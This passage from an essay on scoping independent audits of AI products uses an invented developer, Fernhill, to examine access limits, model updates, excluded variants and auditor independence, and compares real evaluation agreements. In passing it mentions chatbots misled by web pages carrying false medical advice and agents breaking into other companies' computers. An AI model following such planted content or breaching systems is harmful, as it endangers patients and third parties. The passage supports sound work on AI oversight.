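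The agreement can at least make the effect of restricted access visible. Suppose Fernhill delivers the June snapshots only two working days before release. The pharmacist can read 960 conversations in that time. If none contains dangerous advice, the auditor can say only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, and she cannot confirm Fernhill's claim of 1 in 1,000 for June. She should publish the weaker figure and disclose that her access was shortened. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, lists scope and access to resources among six kinds of context that a report should give.

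The IAASB's warning about clients who leave out their worst environmental programmes also applies to exclusions here. Fernhill has good reason to exclude its customers' variants, since testing 400 of them would cost far more than testing Fernhill Chat. But suppose customers make 100 million requests a month, of which 55 million go to Fernhill Chat, 15 million come through the API and 30 million go to the variants. The audit then covers at most 55% of requests, while a reader of "Model X, 2027" would probably assume it covered everything.

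Traffic is a poor measure for Heron because it handles no customer requests, yet it might have permission to change the code that runs Fernhill Chat. The report therefore has to describe the internal models' access as well. An accountant wouldn't usually need two measures of what she left out, because an excluded subsidiary is unlikely to change the accounts of the one she is auditing.

### After 31 August

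The usual rule that an auditor need not keep testing after her report would give the hospitals very little assurance. New weights arrive on 1 September, the day after the audit period ends, so the finding would lapse for every user that day.

The clause on later events deals with this by keeping the August versions running for the hospitals until 30 November. The auditor doesn't have to test anything more, and the hospitals get three extra months of use but miss Fernhill's improvements, including any security fixes.

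A frozen model can still become dangerous. If regulators withdraw a common painkiller in October, the August version may go on recommending it, although it met the criteria when the auditor tested it. The clause on changes misses this case because it lists only things that Fernhill does. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a filing under an international reporting scheme, gives a wider set of reasons for repeating attack tests, which may be repeated periodically, after changes to infrastructure or code, or in response to threats. Fernhill's agreement needs a similar trigger for important changes in medical guidance.

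The reliance clause requires the hospitals to assume that a finding has lapsed unless the status page lists their version, whereas readers of older audit reports tend to assume that a finding still holds until they hear otherwise.

### Three changes during the audit

On 9 June, Fernhill finds that X handles Spanish badly, trains it for two more days and releases the new checkpoint on 11 June, still called X. On 12 July, Fernhill adds web search to Fernhill Chat. On 16 August, its staff replace Heron with a stronger model, Heron 2, which Fernhill plans to sell as X from October.

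| Change | What "Model X, 2027" lets the auditor conclude | What the longer agreement lets her conclude |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The version she tested met the criteria. The agreement gives her no right to know that Fernhill has replaced it | The 1 June version met the criteria. The 11 June version is not covered until she tests it |
| Web search | X met the criteria without search. Fernhill can still advertise that its model passed an audit | Fernhill Chat met the criteria with search off. Nothing follows about search |
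| Heron 2 | Nothing about Heron 2, although her report will seem to cover it once it takes the name X | The finding on Fernhill Chat stands. Heron 2 exists, she has not tested it, and selling it as X will call for new tests |

A careful auditor with the one-line scope could still record the exact snapshot and settings in her report, but Fernhill wouldn't have to tell her about later changes or pay for more tests. If she asked for either in June, Fernhill could reply that she had agreed to audit Model X and that Model X was still on sale.

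Some decisions remain hard under the longer agreement. Testing the June repair would take ten working days, until 25 June, and Fernhill will replace the checkpoint on 1 July. The auditor also has to test the July versions during the same fortnight. She might reasonably decide that less than a week of coverage isn't worth another 80 hours of reading. Her report would then leave out 11 to 30 June, 20 of the period's 184 days (about 11%). The hospitals could avoid the gap if Fernhill kept the 1 June version running for them.

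Fernhill can leave web search off for the hospitals' accounts, in which case the system their patients use doesn't change. For other users, the auditor would have to test what happens when the chatbot reads web pages that contain false medical advice.

Heron 2 shows the limit of a product audit. The longer agreement stops Fernhill from passing off the new model as an audited one, which is all the hospitals need. But it gives no assurance that Heron 2 is safe inside Fernhill. An insurer worried about agents breaking into other companies' computers would have to ask for an audit of Fernhill itself.

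### How published terms compare

Fernhill's agreement is invented, but some real terms are public. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, says it applies the standard by testing pre-release snapshots as close as possible to the form the developer will deploy, including their tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for snapshots without filters or safety training. Its reports disclose which configurations it could use, how long it had access and whether that access was inadequate. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable results.

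These practices cover much of Fernhill's boundary and access clauses. They don't require the developer to report later changes, and they set no expiry date, though SecureBio promises to publish corrections if it finds errors or changes its opinion. This is reasonable for an evaluator that examines one snapshot before a launch, but a reader who wants to know about the product six months later needs more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, has the same gap. Its five conditions cover independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation and access like that of senior staff. None covers what happens to a finding when the system changes, although the letter says its list is not comprehensive.

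OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The excerpts mention "versions and snapshots" to define what is confidential. A model version counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the tester's proposed publication date. Its outputs are then confidential, and the tester needs written approval to publish them.

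On these terms, the Fernhill auditor would struggle to explain her scope. If she tested the July snapshots and Fernhill then trained X a little more before release, her results would concern a version that the public never received, so she would need Fernhill's permission to publish them. The excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential, so she couldn't show the hospitals the table of clauses without permission either. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, but Fernhill would have updated X at least 24 times by then.

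OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the results. Developers would probably share much less if testers could publish anything they saw. But requiring approval can also affect what readers learn. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had the final say over what went into its system cards, including excerpts from outside evaluators' reports.

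The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 give auditors more freedom in some respects. As Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under Transluce's terms, the Fernhill auditor could study Heron 2 for weeks without being allowed to tell the hospitals anything about it.

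Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving the four organisations such different terms. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but its criticism is fair. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement partly so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Different questions require different access, though, so a standard agreement could standardise the clauses and leave the details of access to each engagement.

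### The case for keeping the old rules

Brown gives the clearest defence of existing practice. He thinks AI auditors waste time when they reinvent rules on independence, evidence and reports, because ISAE 3000 already provides them. He thinks AI auditing still lacks criteria for how AI systems should behave, guidance on systems whose answers vary, and people who understand both auditing and AI. He cites a certificate in AI auditing from ISACA, an association for IT auditors, as one sign that the profession is building these skills.

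Brown's best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to have independent audits, including of the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. Brown reports that the framework worked but that auditors largely lacked criteria for the algorithms' behaviour. His firm, BABL AI, had lobbied for this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

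Internal auditors also have experience with subjects that change. Gomez and colleagues, who draw on the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describe how an internal auditor studies the organisation, assesses its risks and builds an "audit universe", the list of everything she might examine. She then chooses from it and can update her plan once a year, at intervals during the year, or continuously as the risks change. A new model at Fernhill would be another entry on the list.

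Standards bodies seem to expect general rules to last longer than technical methods. NIST, the American standards institute, has outlined a high-level standard for testing AI that would not prescribe methods, because they are changing so quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), but it wanted that guidance in an appendix and did not ask for a different framework.

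### The case that the order of work changes

The opposing view is that an auditor of AI can't finish scoping before she starts testing, because she discovers part of the object along the way. Its supporters tend to imply this rather than argue it at length. Manheim and colleagues come close to arguing it when they describe AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that ran several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models that only produced text couldn't do this. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-3.5 had not suggested such uses. An auditor who had agreed in 2022 to examine everything anyone thought relevant would have left these uses out.

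Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, which is a compromise between fixed and flexible scoping. In recent practice, too, scope seems to be negotiated more than fixed in advance. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, initially had two days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, the company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. In November, OpenAI and METR had agreed on one assessment but were still discussing the scope of another.

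The old rules already let auditors revise their plans for examining the agreed object. At Fernhill, however, the object itself is incomplete when the auditor signs, and it changes with every monthly update.

Whether this matters depends on what she is asked to conclude. If the hospitals wanted to know only whether Fernhill tested and approved each update properly, she could agree on the scope in February and apply the cloud auditor's methods with few changes. She would treat new checkpoints as more changes to sample. Brown's Digital Services Act example applies here, since he says most of the Act's requirements concerned procedures. It is weaker evidence about audits of behaviour, which he says auditors were not ready to do.

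For a conclusion about behaviour, the headings of the old agreement survive because an auditor still needs to identify her subject, justify what she leaves out and say who may rely on her. But she can no longer assume that she can name the whole object before she starts, that she can infer much about August from a sample taken in March, or that a finding holds until someone reports a problem. Scoping therefore needs more rework than Brown suggests, although most of the changes are new clauses within his framework.

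Leaving the scope open has a serious drawback, because each renegotiation gives the developer another chance to pressure the auditor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't deal with a developer that uses future access to influence a current evaluation. He also criticises its employment check, which covers concurrent work for the developer but not pending job offers. He points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. An auditor who has to ask Fernhill for new access every month, while hoping for next year's contract, is in a weak position to insist on it.

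She should therefore settle as much as possible in February, including which events call for new tests and who pays for them. Some changes will still fall outside the list. If Fernhill adds a feature nobody foresaw and refuses to let her test it, she can't force Fernhill to cooperate. The agreement should at least let her mark the affected versions as "not covered" on the status page without Fernhill's permission.
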